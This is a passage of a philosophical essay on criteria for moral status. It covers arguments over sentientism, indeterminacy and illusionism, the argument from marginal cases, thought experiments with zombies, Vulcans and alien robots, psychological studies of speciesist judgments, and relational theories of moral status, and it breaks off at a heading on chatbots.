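In *Preserving the Normative Significance of Sentience*, Dung accepts a few borderline cases but not indeterminacy on this scale. Evolution is gradual, so there were probably animals whose brains only just counted as having a neocortex. Any ground of moral status that consists in physical processes, including desire and rationality, will have such cases. Dung adds that ethics has borderline cases anyway. Someone may be obliged to give $10 a month to charity but not $1 million, and it is hard to believe that the obligation ends at an exact cent.

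This is a good answer to ordinary vagueness, which Birch also considers mild, because few living species are likely to fall in the borderline region. It doesn't help with the choice between the functional and the neural property, which affects most animals.

Dung argues that the larger problem arises only for type-B physicalists, who think that consciousness is physical but that nobody could work out the facts about it from the physical facts by reasoning alone. They have to say that the ordinary idea of consciousness is either largely wrong or nearly empty, so it can't help to determine what the word refers to. Type-A physicalists think that the facts about consciousness could be worked out this way, because the ordinary idea of consciousness is already an idea of something functional or physical. That idea might include the beliefs that a being that reports an object is usually conscious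 of it, and that a system that merely looks up its responses, like the Blockhead twin, is not. Dung compares this to how people picked out water as a clear, odourless liquid that freezes at 0°C. The word then referred to H2O, even in samples that didn't fit the description.

Without trying to prove type-A physicalism, he argues that we must give up either type-B physicalism or the moral importance of consciousness, and that type-B physicalism is more doubtful than the moral importance of consciousness, which nearly all ethicists accept. The philosopher Brian Cutter goes further and treats the threat of indeterminacy as a reason to reject reductive materialism altogether. It may be legitimate to settle a question about the mind by its moral consequences, but this reasoning will persuade only those who are very sure that consciousness matters, and the argument from justification is meant to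 make people less sure of that.

Kammerer replies to Dung that the concept of phenomenal consciousness very likely comes from introspection, since its most influential definitions all appeal to the first-person point of view. He also denies that widely shared beliefs would decide between the neural and the functional property. The belief about look-up tables fits both. Many people doubt that a system like the Global Brain, with people in place of neurons, would be conscious, which favours the neural property. But many also believe that you would stay conscious if surgeons gradually replaced your neurons with silicon parts that did the same job, which favours the functional one. Philosophers disagree about which of these intuitions is stronger.

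Dung suggested that people's idea of consciousness includes the belief that it is rarely indeterminate, and that this belief helps the word refer to something determinate. Kammerer replies with a story about identical twins, Elias and Ernest, who avoid being seen together and both introduce themselves as "Bob". Someone who meets them may be certain that Bob is one man, but that certainty doesn't make "Bob" refer to Elias rather than Ernest.

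The twins convincingly answer the suggestion. The disagreement among philosophers is weaker evidence, because chemists once disagreed about the nature of water while talking about the same substance. But water had one underlying structure to discover, whereas consciousness may have two equally good candidates. Whether it does depends partly on unfinished science. Birch assumes that researchers will eventually agree on a single functional property and a single neural one, which he admits is optimistic. He thinks it very unlikely that many animals other than mammals share the neural property.

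### The argument from justification

Suppose somebody solves this problem by showing that consciousness can only be the broadcasting of information, and biologists then find such broadcasting in crabs. Kammerer would still ask why broadcasting information should give a crab moral status. People are sure their own pain is bad when they attend to it, but what they seem to be attending to is nothing like a broadcast.

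The argument from justification aims to remove a reason for believing that experience has special value, not to show that it has none. If a clock reads noon and you learn that it stopped yesterday, you lose your reason to believe that it is noon, although it may well be noon. Kammerer gives the example of people who obey God because He is perfectly good. If what they called God turned out to be aliens running a simulation, God would exist in a sense, but they would lose their reason to obey.

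Kammerer suspects that people infer the badness of pain from their concept of pain rather than strictly observing it, since they know that a kind of pain they have never felt would be bad. He thinks this makes the problem worse, because if nothing in the brain matches the concept, what people infer from it may not be true of anything real. Dung points out that sentientists appeal to interests and to pairs of imaginary cases, such as surgery with and without an anaesthetic, as well as to introspection. The difficulty also affects these thought experiments, because readers who judge the surgery much worse without an anaesthetic are applying the same concept of pain.

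Kammerer allows for two views of how much support this removes. On the strong view, introspection gives no reason to believe that experience has special value, so a sentientist would need an argument that doesn't depend on how pain seems. On the weak view, introspection still gives some reason, but no more than people have for their other moral impressions, which are sometimes badly wrong. Kammerer's example is Kant's conviction that masturbation is a very serious wrong.

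If only the weak reading is correct, sentience may still be the best-supported ground of moral status. Sentience would lose its privileged position, but people who ground moral status in rationality or desire also rely on impressions about what matters. Nearly everyone shares the impression that agony is bad, and it has survived a great deal of scrutiny. The strong reading would be much more damaging, but it is correct only if people who are wrong about the nature of pain also have no insight into its badness.

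### Whether mistakes about pain extend to its badness

Dung denies that materialism undermines the judgment that pain is bad. Materialists usually accept that people can tell whether they are in pain or seeing a red tomato. He thinks introspection is unreliable only where it makes experience seem non-physical, and that judging pain to be bad implies nothing about what pain is made of. He cites Luke Muehlhauser's suggestion that a person with a sore foot thinks something like "Whatever this is, this is really bad", which could be true of a process in the brain. Dung also mentions that cultural history may explain most of the intuition that consciousness isn't physical. If it does, the intuition could be false without giving us much reason to distrust the sense that pain is bad.

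Kammerer answers that great certainty is easily undermined. Discovering a mistake in the Bible is a serious problem for someone who considers it the infallible word of God, but not for someone who thinks it merely contains some historical truth. Many people think the badness of pain is beyond doubt, and he argues that systematic errors in introspection are enough to undermine that degree of confidence.

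One of those errors is to think that we know pain directly. Kammerer thinks this apparent directness is probably why pain's badness seemed so certain, but a materialist of the kind he has in mind must deny that anyone knows their experiences this way.

Kammerer adds that Dung's comparison with seeing tomatoes doesn't help distinctive sentientism. People treat experience as extraordinary when they judge that it has a special value, just as they do when they mistakenly judge it non-physical, but not when they tell pain apart from the smell of hot chocolate. He admits that his opponents could propose yet another way of sorting reliable judgments from unreliable ones, and that it is hard to assess exactly how much support is lost.

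The points about certainty establish only the weak reading. A believer who stops believing that the Bible is infallible can still accept most of it. The point about special value is more serious, and it doesn't depend on materialism. You can find that a pain is bad by attending to it, but you can't find out this way that an unconscious state doesn't matter.

In *Non-human moral status*, Shepherd uses this gap to argue against the "judgment of necessity", his term for the belief that moral status requires consciousness. People try to picture an unconscious mind by imagining their own mind without consciousness, find nothing of value there, and conclude that such a mind contains nothing of value. Shepherd thinks this conclusion rests on ignorance, because nobody has access to what might be valuable in such a mind.

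Veit and Browning, in *Defending Sentientism*, reply that critics still have to explain why unfelt states would matter. Even simple machines evaluate things, and hardly anyone thinks those evaluations matter morally. This is a fair request, but sentientists have to justify their own view too. If introspection can't compare felt states with unfelt ones, they need another reason to think that only felt states matter, such as the argument from interests.

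### The argument from illusionism

Shepherd also asks what would happen to the judgment that moral status requires phenomenal consciousness if strong illusionism were true and there were no phenomenal consciousness. If the judgment still held, no human or animal would have moral status. Shepherd sets this option aside and considers the view that consciousness would give beings moral status if any were conscious, but that in our world something else does.

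An illusionist who takes this view has to explain why so many philosophers have thought otherwise. Shepherd suggests that people correctly notice important features of their own minds, such as pains, the recognition of having achieved a goal, and the pursuit of projects they value. But they can't clearly separate these features from the illusory qualities that seem attached to them, so they attribute the importance to those qualities instead. Shepherd doesn't endorse illusionism, but he says that if he came to accept it, he would stop trusting introspection to identify what gives him moral status. He concludes that governments shouldn't base policy on the judgment of necessity alone.

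Veit and Browning object that he has misunderstood illusionism. They say that illusionists such as Dennett and Keith Frankish accept that consciousness exists and that people suffer, and deny only that consciousness and suffering are what philosophers usually take them to be. If so, the argument works only against people who think that moral status requires phenomenal properties in a narrow sense. Veit and Browning are sentientists themselves, and they describe their view of consciousness as close to illusionism.

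Veit and Browning are right that the two views are compatible. Someone who learns that suffering is a brain process that merely seems to be something more can still care about it, but this doesn't show that their concern is justified. Veit and Browning write that "the felt aspect itself is what brings about value", and an illusionist has to say what the felt aspect is if there are no phenomenal properties. If it is a certain brain process, we need to know why that process matters more than similar unconscious ones. Kammerer thinks both of his arguments apply in this case.

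Shepherd (2024), in *Sentience, Vulcans, and zombies*, also considers whether consciousness is necessary for moral status. He thinks Vulcans, who are conscious but feel no pleasure or pain, give us some reason to accept that consciousness can matter without those feelings. He also thinks the possible explanations of why it matters may allow a being with no consciousness to matter too.

### Premises still in dispute

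Anyone who rejects materialism can avoid both of Kammerer's arguments. Dualists think that consciousness is not physical. They can say that it is just as it seems, that a crab either has it or lacks it, and that we know its value by introspection. They would still have to find out which animals have it and explain how something non-physical fits into a scientific account of the world.

Some materialist theories also avoid indeterminacy. Integrated information theory, on one interpretation, assigns every physical system a definite degree of consciousness. But Kammerer notes that it assigns some very simple physical networks a higher degree than human beings. He concludes that if this theory is true, consciousness is very unlikely to be what distinguishes the beings that matter.

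Other materialists can dispute whether the concept of consciousness comes from introspection, whether the functional and neural properties are equally good candidates, and whether errors about the nature of pain make people unreliable about its value. Some moral philosophers can also accept widespread indeterminacy. If there are no moral facts independent of human attitudes, it is less alarming that people have to decide how to classify the crab. Kammerer thinks the argument from justification probably needs fewer assumptions than the argument from indeterminacy. Its conclusion is also weaker, since experience may still have all the value people believe it has.

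### Desire in place of sentience

Kammerer suggests that ethics could be based on desire instead. An animal's pain would then be bad because the animal wants it to stop, however it feels. Carruthers had argued in *Sympathy and subjectivity* (1999) that the most basic mental harm is the thwarting of a desire, not a feeling. Kammerer also mentions a Kantian ethics based on reason as a possible replacement.

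Kammerer thinks his functional definition of desire protects it from both arguments. Any state that plays the right role is a desire, and because the definition makes no use of introspection, doubts about introspection don't undermine the reasons for thinking desires matter. Scientists can also use ordinary experiments to study what animals want. Dawkins recommends this kind of approach until the science of consciousness has made more progress, whereas Kammerer thinks it should be permanent.

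Kammerer warns against treating desire as a new simple solution. The simplest desires may do little more than crudely register a state of affairs as good or bad, which on some views even bacteria can do. At the other extreme, a person can want something to flourish in its own way and also want to keep wanting this, an attitude close to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called "caring". Kammerer thinks that caring matters more than the simplest desires, with many degrees in between, and that ethicists should expect to revise these distinctions as they learn more about minds.

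Carruthers believes that people who care about animals can go on much as before without appealing to consciousness. Kammerer disagrees, since they cared partly because they believed they knew from their own case how bad pain is. He suspects that people once thought goodness and badness belonged to things themselves, so that a drink seemed good in itself to a thirsty person. When ancient thinkers such as Democritus began to doubt this, they located value in experience instead, where it seemed they could know it with certainty. If that certainty is an illusion too, he thinks we may need to revise the concept of value itself, though he doesn't say how much.

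The proposal still has to explain why satisfying desires matters. Kammerer says that when a creature desires something, that thing starts to matter to it. This sounds obvious, but perhaps only because human desires usually involve feeling. Kammerer insists on a concept of desire with no phenomenal component, and under that concept, Quinn's man who switches on radios seems to have a desire that does him no good to satisfy.

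Indeterminacy may also return, because one can describe the role of a desire loosely or in detail. A bacterium that swims towards sugar might satisfy a loose description, while a very detailed one might exclude all but humans. Kammerer can reply that if importance increases by degrees, less depends on where the word "desire" begins to apply. But a sentientist could say something similar about consciousness, and give more weight to a crab's states the more closely they resemble human experiences in what they do and how the nervous system produces them. This would give up the sharp boundary between beings that matter and beings that don't, but the cook would still have a reason to stun the crab.

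## The demand that a criterion match moral intuitions

Many of the arguments so far depend on how readers react to a case. Someone who sees nothing wrong with slipping meat into a vegan's stew, or with killing a Vulcan to save an hour's drive, will find several of these arguments unconvincing. Philosophers call such reactions intuitions, meaning judgments that seem true to a person who hasn't inferred them from a theory. Part of the demand for fit is that a criterion's verdicts agree with these intuitions.

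People have intuitions about what counts morally and how much. For example, they think that newborns count and teacups don't, and that an infant counts far more than a pig.

People also have intuitions about why a being counts. Most people think that kicking a dog wrongs the dog, whereas Kant's reason for forbidding it concerns only other human beings. A theory can therefore give the right verdict and still fit intuitions badly because it gives the wrong reason.

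### Reflective equilibrium

A criterion isn't expected to match every passing reaction. A tired nurse, for example, may briefly feel that a difficult patient doesn't matter. John Rawls distinguished such reactions from considered judgments, which people make when they are calm, know the relevant facts, have nothing to gain from the answer, and stay confident after thinking it over.

Reflective equilibrium, named by Rawls, starts from considered judgments and looks for principles that explain them. Suppose a cook judges that it is wrong to scald a cat and fine to boil a live crab. He tries out the principle that it is wrong to cause severe pain for a small convenience. The principle explains his judgment about the cat, but if crabs feel pain, it also implies that boiling the crab is wrong. He can change his mind about boiling crabs, look harder at the evidence that they feel pain, or restrict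 the principle to mammals. If he restricts it, he has to ask whether he can accept the other consequences, such as that scalding a parrot would be fine. He stops when he can accept all his principles and judgments together, and starts again when a new case conflicts with them.

A wider version of the method also includes rival moral theories and facts about where people's judgments come from. If the cook learns that he would stop caring about cats if they had no fur, he has a reason to reconsider his judgments about both animals.

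The usual objection is that a set of beliefs can be coherent and wrong. A slave owner could adjust his principles to fit his judgments. This is harder but still possible under the wider version, because he would also have to defend his beliefs about the people he enslaved. The method also leaves open how much weight to give a firm judgment against an attractive principle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, McMahan holds that even firm convictions about moral status must be open to criticism, especially when they conflict with other deep convictions, while Singer gives such convictions no presumptive authority.

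### The argument from marginal cases

Proposed criteria have the most trouble matching the conviction that all human beings matter equally and matter more than any animal. In the argument from marginal cases, this difficulty takes the form of three claims that can't all be true.

1. All human beings have full moral status.
2. Animals such as pigs and chimpanzees don't have full moral status.
3. Some human beings don't differ in any morally relevant way from some of these animals.

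The claims conflict because a difference in moral status needs a relevant difference to explain it. Most people believe the first two. The support for the third is that some humans seem to lack the capacities philosophers usually cite, such as rationality, self-consciousness and moral responsibility.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the term "radical cognitive disability" for a disability that limits or prevents the development of such capacities. It defines the group by stipulation and doesn't assume that any particular person belongs to it. The philosopher Eva Kittay sees no reason to assume that anyone does. McMahan thinks it very likely that some people do, because the brain develops gradually before and after birth, and its development can stop at any stage. Even if he is right, these people are very hard to identify, because the available tests can miss unusual and nonverbal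 ways of thinking. Some critics find the comparison with animals offensive and unnecessary. Others reject the word "marginal" because it treats nondisabled adults as the standard and implies that everyone else's moral status needs an argument.

The conflict also appears in medical research. Most people accept experiments that harm or kill primates if the results could contribute significantly to human health and the researchers minimise the harm. But even if a person with a cognitive disability understands a potentially harmful study no better than a monkey would, researchers may not enrol that person unless the study is likely to benefit them, the risk is negligible and a legal representative consents.

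### Ways out of the inconsistency

The most direct objection to the third claim is that being human is itself the relevant difference. DeGrazia and Millum think it arbitrary to pick out one biological kind, but some philosophers appeal instead to what is normal for the kind. Thomas Scanlon suggests that we owe a justification for our actions to any being whose kind normally has attitudes that respond to reasons, even if that being doesn't. This view isn't biased towards humans, since it would give a disabled Martian the same protection if Martians were normally rational.

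McMahan calls this "moral alchemy" because it turns facts about some individuals into demands about how to treat others. James Rachels imagines a chimpanzee that learns to read and write. If we must treat individuals according to what is normal for their species, a university should turn the chimpanzee away. This case is a problem only for someone who says that the species norm is all that counts. Scanlon could let the chimpanzee in on its own merits and keep the norm as an additional way to qualify, but McMahan's objection still applies to him.

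Other philosophers deny that being human needs any further justification. Cora Diamond argues that people learn what a human being is partly by learning how to treat one. For instance, we give human beings names, and we don't eat them even when they are dead. On this view, "human being" was never a purely biological idea, so nobody has to get from biology to ethics. This describes most people's thinking well, so it fits their intuitions about why humans matter better than most theories do. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that philosophers who take this view disagree about whether an early embryo is a human being in their sense, which is surprising if the concept is so basic to moral thought.

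A different proposal is that all humans at least have the potential for rationality. Joel Feinberg objected that someone's potential for an attribute is no reason to treat them as if they already had it. A medical student is a potential surgeon, but she isn't allowed to operate yet. The proposal also doesn't cover all humans, because some people with radical cognitive disabilities never had this potential in any ordinary sense. Perhaps they would have become rational with different genes, but so would a pig with enough genetic changes.

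Two refinements are meant to include these people but not pigs. Matthew Liao proposes that having the genetic basis for moral agency is enough for full moral status, which would also include almost all human embryos. Kagan proposes that it is enough that a being could have had the capacities of a typical human. DeGrazia replies that someone who missed out on those capacities may have been unlucky, but that this bad luck is not a basis for moral status.

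Perhaps a person's moral status depends on her relations with others. Scanlon also says that being "of human born" gives the rest of us a strong reason to treat someone as we treat other humans. McMahan points out that intelligent Martians wouldn't share this reason, so a disabled person would have full status in relation to us but not to them. In another version, parents must treat their disabled child as an equal, and other people must respect the parents' duty. But the child's protection then weakens if her parents die or abandon her. This version also gives the wrong reason, since most people think that harming an orphan with a radical cognitive disability wrongs her, whether or not she has any relatives.

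The remaining option is to give up one of the first two claims. McMahan thinks we should revise traditional beliefs about animals more than traditional beliefs about people with severe cognitive disabilities, but he doesn't think treating animals better is enough to solve the problem. On the traditional view, it is seriously wrong to kill an infant with anencephaly, who lacks most of the brain and, McMahan assumes, any capacity for consciousness. If that is right, and nothing relevant separates this infant from an animal that also lacks that capacity, then killing the animal is seriously wrong too. McMahan finds that unacceptable. Yet if we lower the status of some humans instead, we may have to permit experiments on them that most people would find abhorrent.

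Curtis and Vehmas reply in the manner of G. E. Moore, who thought he could be surer that he had hands than that any sceptical argument was sound. They say we are more confident that all humans are equal to one another and superior to animals than we are in the arguments against this. It is reasonable to keep the claims we are surest of, but people aren't equally sure of both parts of this one. Most people are much surer that nobody may perform a lethal experiment on a disabled child than that somebody may perform it on a chimpanzee. So the reply supports the status of humans better than it supports the low status of animals.

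The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a compromise: presuming in practice that every human has full moral status. One reason is that people tend to underestimate those with cognitive disabilities, who are terribly harmed by the mistake. The other is that acting on the presumption can make it true. Relatives and carers report that the longer they spend with someone who seemed unable to communicate, the more they can tell about that person's wishes and moods, and people develop further when others treat them as able to respond. The compromise keeps the practice most people want, but they may find the reason for it grudging. If better tests became available, we could withdraw the presumption from some people, and we would have to regard that as progress.

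### Zombies, Vulcans and alien robots

Reactions to real people involve love, pity and the fear of abuse, so it is hard to tell which property someone is responding to. Philosophers therefore also use invented beings, whose properties they can change one at a time.

Chalmers uses zombies to test whether consciousness matters. You have to choose which of two tracks a runaway trolley goes down. If there is a conscious human on one and a zombie on the other, choosing to save the human suggests that consciousness counts for something. If you would still save the human when five zombies would die instead, you probably think that zombies lack full moral status. To find out whether you think they have any, he puts a conscious chicken on one track and a planet of zombies on the other.

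Chalmers would save the human in the first two cases, though he is less sure when there are five zombies. His intuitions about the chicken are unclear, but in practice he would let it die. He would do so even if he were certain that the zombies weren't conscious, because he isn't certain that only conscious beings matter. He says that if there were even one chance in a thousand that a zombie's life counts for as much as the chicken's, saving a thousand zombies instead would be sensible. He also thinks that zombies might be intelligent and rational, and that these traits might matter by themselves.

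So a choice about the chicken can reflect a person's doubts about moral theory as much as their view of zombies. The choices that involve a human have a different weakness, because people decide whom to rescue partly by how much each would lose, and a being can have less to lose without having a lower moral status. You might save the human because she would lose forty years of experiences, and still think it wrong to kill a zombie for its organs. Readers may also imagine the case wrongly, since someone who pictures five people shouting for help has probably pictured frightened people rather than zombies. But that mistake would favour the zombies, so it can't explain why many people would still save the human.

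The Vulcans in Chalmers's thought experiments are conscious but feel no pleasure or suffering. He thinks that one should not kill five Vulcans to save one ordinary human, and that a Vulcan's life matters about as much as a human's. To support this, he considers humans whose joys and sorrows are very faint. If they matter as much as anyone else, it is hard to see why losing those faint feelings should make a large difference. If they matter only a little, real people with a narrow emotional range would matter less than others, which he calls monstrous.

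This argument makes the capacity for good and bad feelings look like an arbitrary cut-off, but one could ask Chalmers a similar question about a being with very faint consciousness and a being with none. Anyone who thinks a property that comes in degrees makes an all-or-nothing difference has to explain why the line falls where it does.

A reader may also care about Vulcans because they think, have goals and judge some things to be important, rather than simply because they are conscious. Chalmers himself suspects that Vulcans matter because of their conscious thought and agency. He is much less sure about a blob on the ocean floor that has occasional experiences of brightness and nothing else, an example that Declan Smithies uses against him. So the Vulcan case may show that a being can matter without pleasure or pain, but it doesn't show that every conscious being matters. The name can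 also mislead readers, because the Vulcans on *Star Trek* can presumably feel pain, and they have emotions that they have learned to control.

Smithies suggests that people who want to protect Vulcans are confusing moral status with a wider kind of importance, the kind a forest has because of what it does for others. Chalmers answers that killing a Vulcan still seems about as bad as killing a human, even if we stipulate that the death would affect nobody else. This is a good answer if readers can base their reactions only on what the author stipulates.

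Kagan tests whether a being could matter morally without being conscious. He imagines a civilisation of alien robots who have complex aims and make plans to achieve them, but have no experiences. A scientist has captured one and is about to dissect it. Its mother begs the scientist to stop and objects that the scientist has no right to do this. Kagan thinks that dissecting the robot would be morally horrendous because it has agency.

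Kagan wants to isolate agency, but a pleading mother is about the strongest sign of feeling he could have chosen. Readers may accept that she feels nothing and still respond to her as if she did. A fairer test would replace her with an unemotional letter from the robots' government explaining which of the captive's projects the dissection would interrupt. Many people would probably still object to the dissection, though perhaps fewer would call it horrendous.

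Someone can share Kagan's reaction to the dissection case and still save one human over five zombies in the trolley case. Dissecting the robot would only satisfy a scientist's curiosity, while saving the zombies would mean letting a human die. Together, the two reactions suggest that a rational agent without experiences has some moral status, but not full moral status.

### Experiments on judgments of moral worth

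Philosophers often report their own reactions and assume that other people share them. Kagan, for example, suspects that most of us would comfortably kill one rabbit to save five but would not kill one person to save five. *Are the folk utilitarian about animals?* (Kahane and Caviola, 2022) describes ten studies with 4,662 participants that cast doubt on this. In one, 918 people considered an epidemic in which researchers could save 100 individuals with a vaccine, but only by infecting and killing 10 healthy ones of the same species. Participants rated this from 1 (absolutely wrong) through 4 (neither right nor wrong) to 7 (absolutely right). The average rating was 2.85 for humans, 4.33 for pandas and 4.85 for pigs.

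Kahane and Caviola conclude that most people give animals some protection against being sacrificed for others, but much weaker protection than they give humans. The averages alone don't prove this, since a mix of firm approval and firm disapproval would produce similar figures. But they give little support to the idea that most people are comfortable sacrificing one animal for several.

A criterion that matches what most people think could also match a prejudice. Wilks and Caviola (2021), in *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do*, asked 207 American children aged five to nine and 222 American adults to imagine two sinking boats and choose which to save. When one boat held a human and the other a dog, 85 per cent of the adults saved the human and 8 per cent the dog. Among the children, 35 per cent saved the human, 28 per cent saved the dog, and the rest couldn't decide.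 When the other boat held 100 dogs, 71 per cent of the children saved the dogs, while 61 per cent of the adults still saved the human.

The difference between children and adults remained when there was one passenger on each boat and when the researchers left out children who had saved ten plates over a person, so the children weren't simply choosing the larger number. Children and adults also gave similar ratings of how intelligent humans, dogs and pigs are and how much they can suffer, so different beliefs about animal minds don't seem to explain the gap. In a smaller study, the researchers asked what someone who always does the right thing would choose and got similar results. Wilks and Caviola suggest that people learn the strong preference for humans from their society, probably after the age of nine.

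These results don't show whether the children or the adults are right. People learn many true things from society, including that slavery is wrong. The children's answers also depended on a factor that seems irrelevant, since those in the main study who regularly spent time with dogs valued dogs more. Moral concern also doesn't simply narrow as people grow up. *The developmental origins of moral concern* found that older children are less willing than younger ones to exclude a being from moral concern altogether.

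Adults might favour humans for their greater intelligence rather than their species. In *Becoming Speciesist*, Caviola, Wilks and colleagues (2025) separated these two explanations with a story about magical snow that made some people and some monkeys very clever, and left others unable to speak, solve hard puzzles or plan ahead. The researchers told participants that all the characters could feel pain and emotion equally and could survive on their own. The participants were 64 adults and 58 children in the United States, and 91 adults and 94 children in Spain. The children were six to ten years old. In the table, a score of −1 means that everyone saved the person, and 1 means that everyone saved the monkey.

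| Choice | US adults | US children | Spanish adults | Spanish children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clever person or clever monkey | −0.62 | −0.14 | −0.60 | −0.18 |
| Less clever person or less clever monkey | −0.58 | 0.03 | −0.56 | −0.22 |
| Less clever person or clever monkey | −0.16 | 0.05 | −0.16 | 0.19 |

Adults clearly favoured the person when both had the same abilities, so species seems to count for them in itself. Their preference almost disappeared when the monkey was cleverer, the choice most like a marginal case. This is surprising if people are as sure as philosophers suppose that every human outranks every animal. But the evidence is mixed, since Caviola and colleagues report that in earlier experiments most adults still chose a human over a chimpanzee with greater cognitive abilities. The difference between children and adults was also not significant in Spain when the choice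 was between one person and five monkeys, so it may not be general.

Appearance affects these judgments too. *How to measure capacity for welfare and moral status*, a report by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares ways of helping animals, reviews evidence that people prefer large mammals with big eyes, and that they prefer fur to scales and two or four limbs to six, eight or ten. In one survey, people objected to killing mice and rats for food but typically not for medical research or pest control, probably because they found the idea of eating them disgusting. Judgments about how much animals are worth also vary widely. In one small online survey, the median respondent valued a human life as highly as the lives of 500 chickens, but in an attempt to repeat the survey, the figure was 25.

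Self-interest may have a similar effect. Adults attribute less intelligence and feeling to the animals they farm, according to research cited in *Reasoning to Justify Eating Animals Varies With Age*. A person who wants to keep eating pork has something to gain from believing that pigs don't matter much, so this belief doesn't meet Rawls's conditions for a considered judgment.

Past exclusions give us a further reason to distrust intuitions about moral status. Many people once found slavery natural, and Aristotle defended it by claiming that some people can't deliberate for themselves. People who held such views were often as confident as people today are that crabs don't matter. But because the best-known mistakes of this kind left out beings that mattered, they give us a reason to doubt our intuition about crabs and very little reason to doubt the intuition that all humans matter.

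### Intuitions behind revisionary criteria

No one has proposed a criterion that doesn't rely on intuition at all, though these findings might make someone want one. Someone who wants to replace our present attitudes with equal concern for all suffering must judge that suffering is bad and that it doesn't matter whose it is. Dung accepts that sentientism rests mainly on a deep-seated intuition. Anyone who says the experiments reveal a bias because species is morally irrelevant is also relying on an intuition. A defender of species membership will say that adults in the sinking-boat studies were responding to something that matters.

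Revisionists can answer that general principles are more trustworthy than reactions to cases, since a crab's appearance may influence how people react to its treatment but isn't why anyone accepts that suffering is bad. This answer has some force, but people also test principles against cases. Everyone would reject a principle of equal concern if it implied that torturing infants was harmless.

Finding the cause of an intuition doesn't by itself discredit it. Evolution may have made people favour their own kind, but it also gave them their horror of pain, and few people would conclude that pain isn't bad. An explanation discredits an intuition only if the cause has nothing to do with whether the intuition is true, and deciding that takes moral judgment. This is easiest when the people who have the intuition would themselves reject its cause. Hardly anyone who favours furry animals thinks,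 on reflection, that fur makes a being more important. But many people who favour humans still believe, after reflection, that being human is important, so correcting them would take an argument against that belief as well as an explanation of its cause.

Rethink Priorities admits that no method of comparing animals is free of intuition. It recommends listing features that might matter, such as the intensity of an animal's feelings, its self-awareness and its ability to plan, and then looking for measurable signs of each. Measurement can't settle how much self-awareness should count relative to pain, so someone still has to decide. But other people can see that decision and dispute it, which is hard to do when someone simply feels that a crab matters less than a cat.

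## The demand that a criterion match social practice

A criterion can agree with most people's intuitions about what is wrong and still condemn much of what they do. For example, a cook who judges it wrong to make animals suffer may still boil several crabs a week. Social practice includes this kind of individual conduct as well as what laws and institutions do, such as which animals a court will protect and how a slaughterhouse kills pigs.

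### The gap between judgment and practice

The gap is easiest to see in farming. In March 2026 YouGov surveyed 5,619 British adults for an annual report by three animal charities. According to the RSPCA's *Kindness Index 2026 key findings* (2026), 72% called themselves animal lovers and 68% said they were meat eaters, so at least 40% were both. The share of people who recognised a species as sentient rose from the year before for every species in the survey except dogs, where it stayed at 94%. Yet the share of meat eaters had gone up 6% since 2022.

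These answers don't strictly contradict one another. Someone can love animals and think it fine to eat them if they live well and die quickly. But anyone who holds that view has to care how farmers treat the animals they eat. According to RSPCA Assured's *Together, we’re improving the lives of farmed animals* (2025), about 26% of British farmed animals, counting salmon, are in the charity's own welfare scheme. Other farms may treat their animals well too, but shoppers who never check can't know whether the farms they buy from do.

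Practice is also inconsistent. Delon (2015), in *Against Moral Intrinsicalism*, points out that people name and cherish pet mice, handle laboratory mice carefully before making them suffer and die, and destroy the mice they call pests. Mice in all three groups may have the same mental capacities.

Social practice might matter to the choice of a criterion because it is evidence of what people have learned about morality, because it partly determines what moral status is, or because it limits what a criterion can achieve. These reasons support very different degrees of deference to practice.

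### Practice as evidence

People often know how to do things that they can't explain. A nurse who talks to an unresponsive patient while she washes him may be acting on an understanding of what he is owed that no philosopher has put into words. If a criterion implied that talking to him was pointless, that would be some reason to doubt the criterion.

A long-lived practice is good evidence only if somebody would have noticed and corrected its mistakes. Builders who use a bad method find out when their bridges fall down, but when farmers keep hens badly, the hens suffer and the farmers may make more money. The beings whose moral status is in dispute mostly can't complain, so people are least likely to correct a practice in the cases where they most want its guidance.

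A practice may not reflect what the people who take part in it believe. Faunalytics' *Public Support For Animal Protection In The United States*, based on a survey of 2,074 US residents in August 2024, discusses "pluralistic ignorance", in which people wrongly believe that others care less about animal welfare than they do. Suppose ten colleagues would each prefer that their canteen buy eggs from farms that treat hens better, but each assumes that the other nine would laugh at the suggestion. The canteen will keep buying the cheap eggs, and an observer could not tell from this what the colleagues think hens are owed.

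Judgments may also adapt to practice. Hankins (2024) cites compelling research in which diet plays an important role in how much moral concern people have for animals. The influence may go in either direction, but if eating pork often lowers people's moral concern for pigs, a society's pig farming and its moral judgments about pigs are not independent evidence.

The example of the mice also shows that we have to interpret a practice before using it as evidence. People who kill a pest mouse may be treating it as if it had no moral status, or they may think that it matters but that keeping disease out of the kitchen matters more. The second reading would explain why they kill the mouse, but not why they would use a glue trap when a quicker method was available. Anyone who calls the glue trap a mistake and the care people take of pet mice an insight is already relying on a view about what mice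 are owed.

### Theories on which moral status arises in relations

The philosophers Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel give practice a much larger role. They reject the "properties approach", on which we find out which property matters, check whether a being has it, and work out what we owe the being. They think we can't check for the property as this approach requires. Nobody observes another being's sentience directly. We meet the being as a pet, a pest, a colleague or a product, and our words and habits already influence how its mind appears to us. Someone who calls a robot a machine and keeps it in a cupboard will notice different things about it from someone who names it and talks to it every evening.

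According to *Alignment Is Not Enough* (Pasandi and Pasandi, 2026), Gunkel would have us ask how a machine relates to us instead of what it is, and Coeckelbergh holds that moral status grows through social practices. Coeckelbergh wants us to reflect on our relations, including the words we use, to ask how we want to live with particular beings, and to expect our answers to change as we get to know them. He doesn't infer that we may treat a being however we are used to treating it.

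The argument shows that people see other minds through their relations with them, but it doesn't show that there are no further facts about those minds to discover. A doctor may take a patient's pain less seriously because of his accent, but the patient is still in pain, and the doctor should correct for her prejudice. Similarly, Crook's injured octopuses avoided the chamber where they had received the acid, regardless of what people called them. Gunkel makes a stronger version of the argument, claiming that "sentience" is too poorly defined for there to be any fact to discover. If so, sentience could not be the ground of moral status, but some better-defined property still could.

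Other philosophers hold that relations create obligations directly. Nel Noddings argues that we have obligations to those we are in caring relationships with, provided they can respond to our care in some way. This condition sensibly excludes a car that its owner adores. But a stray dog that nobody has met can respond to kindness as well as a pet can, and it would be odd if the stray began to matter only when somebody fed it. The dog's capacity to respond seems to be what counts, and the dog has that capacity whether or not anyone is there.

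### A relational framework for chatbots

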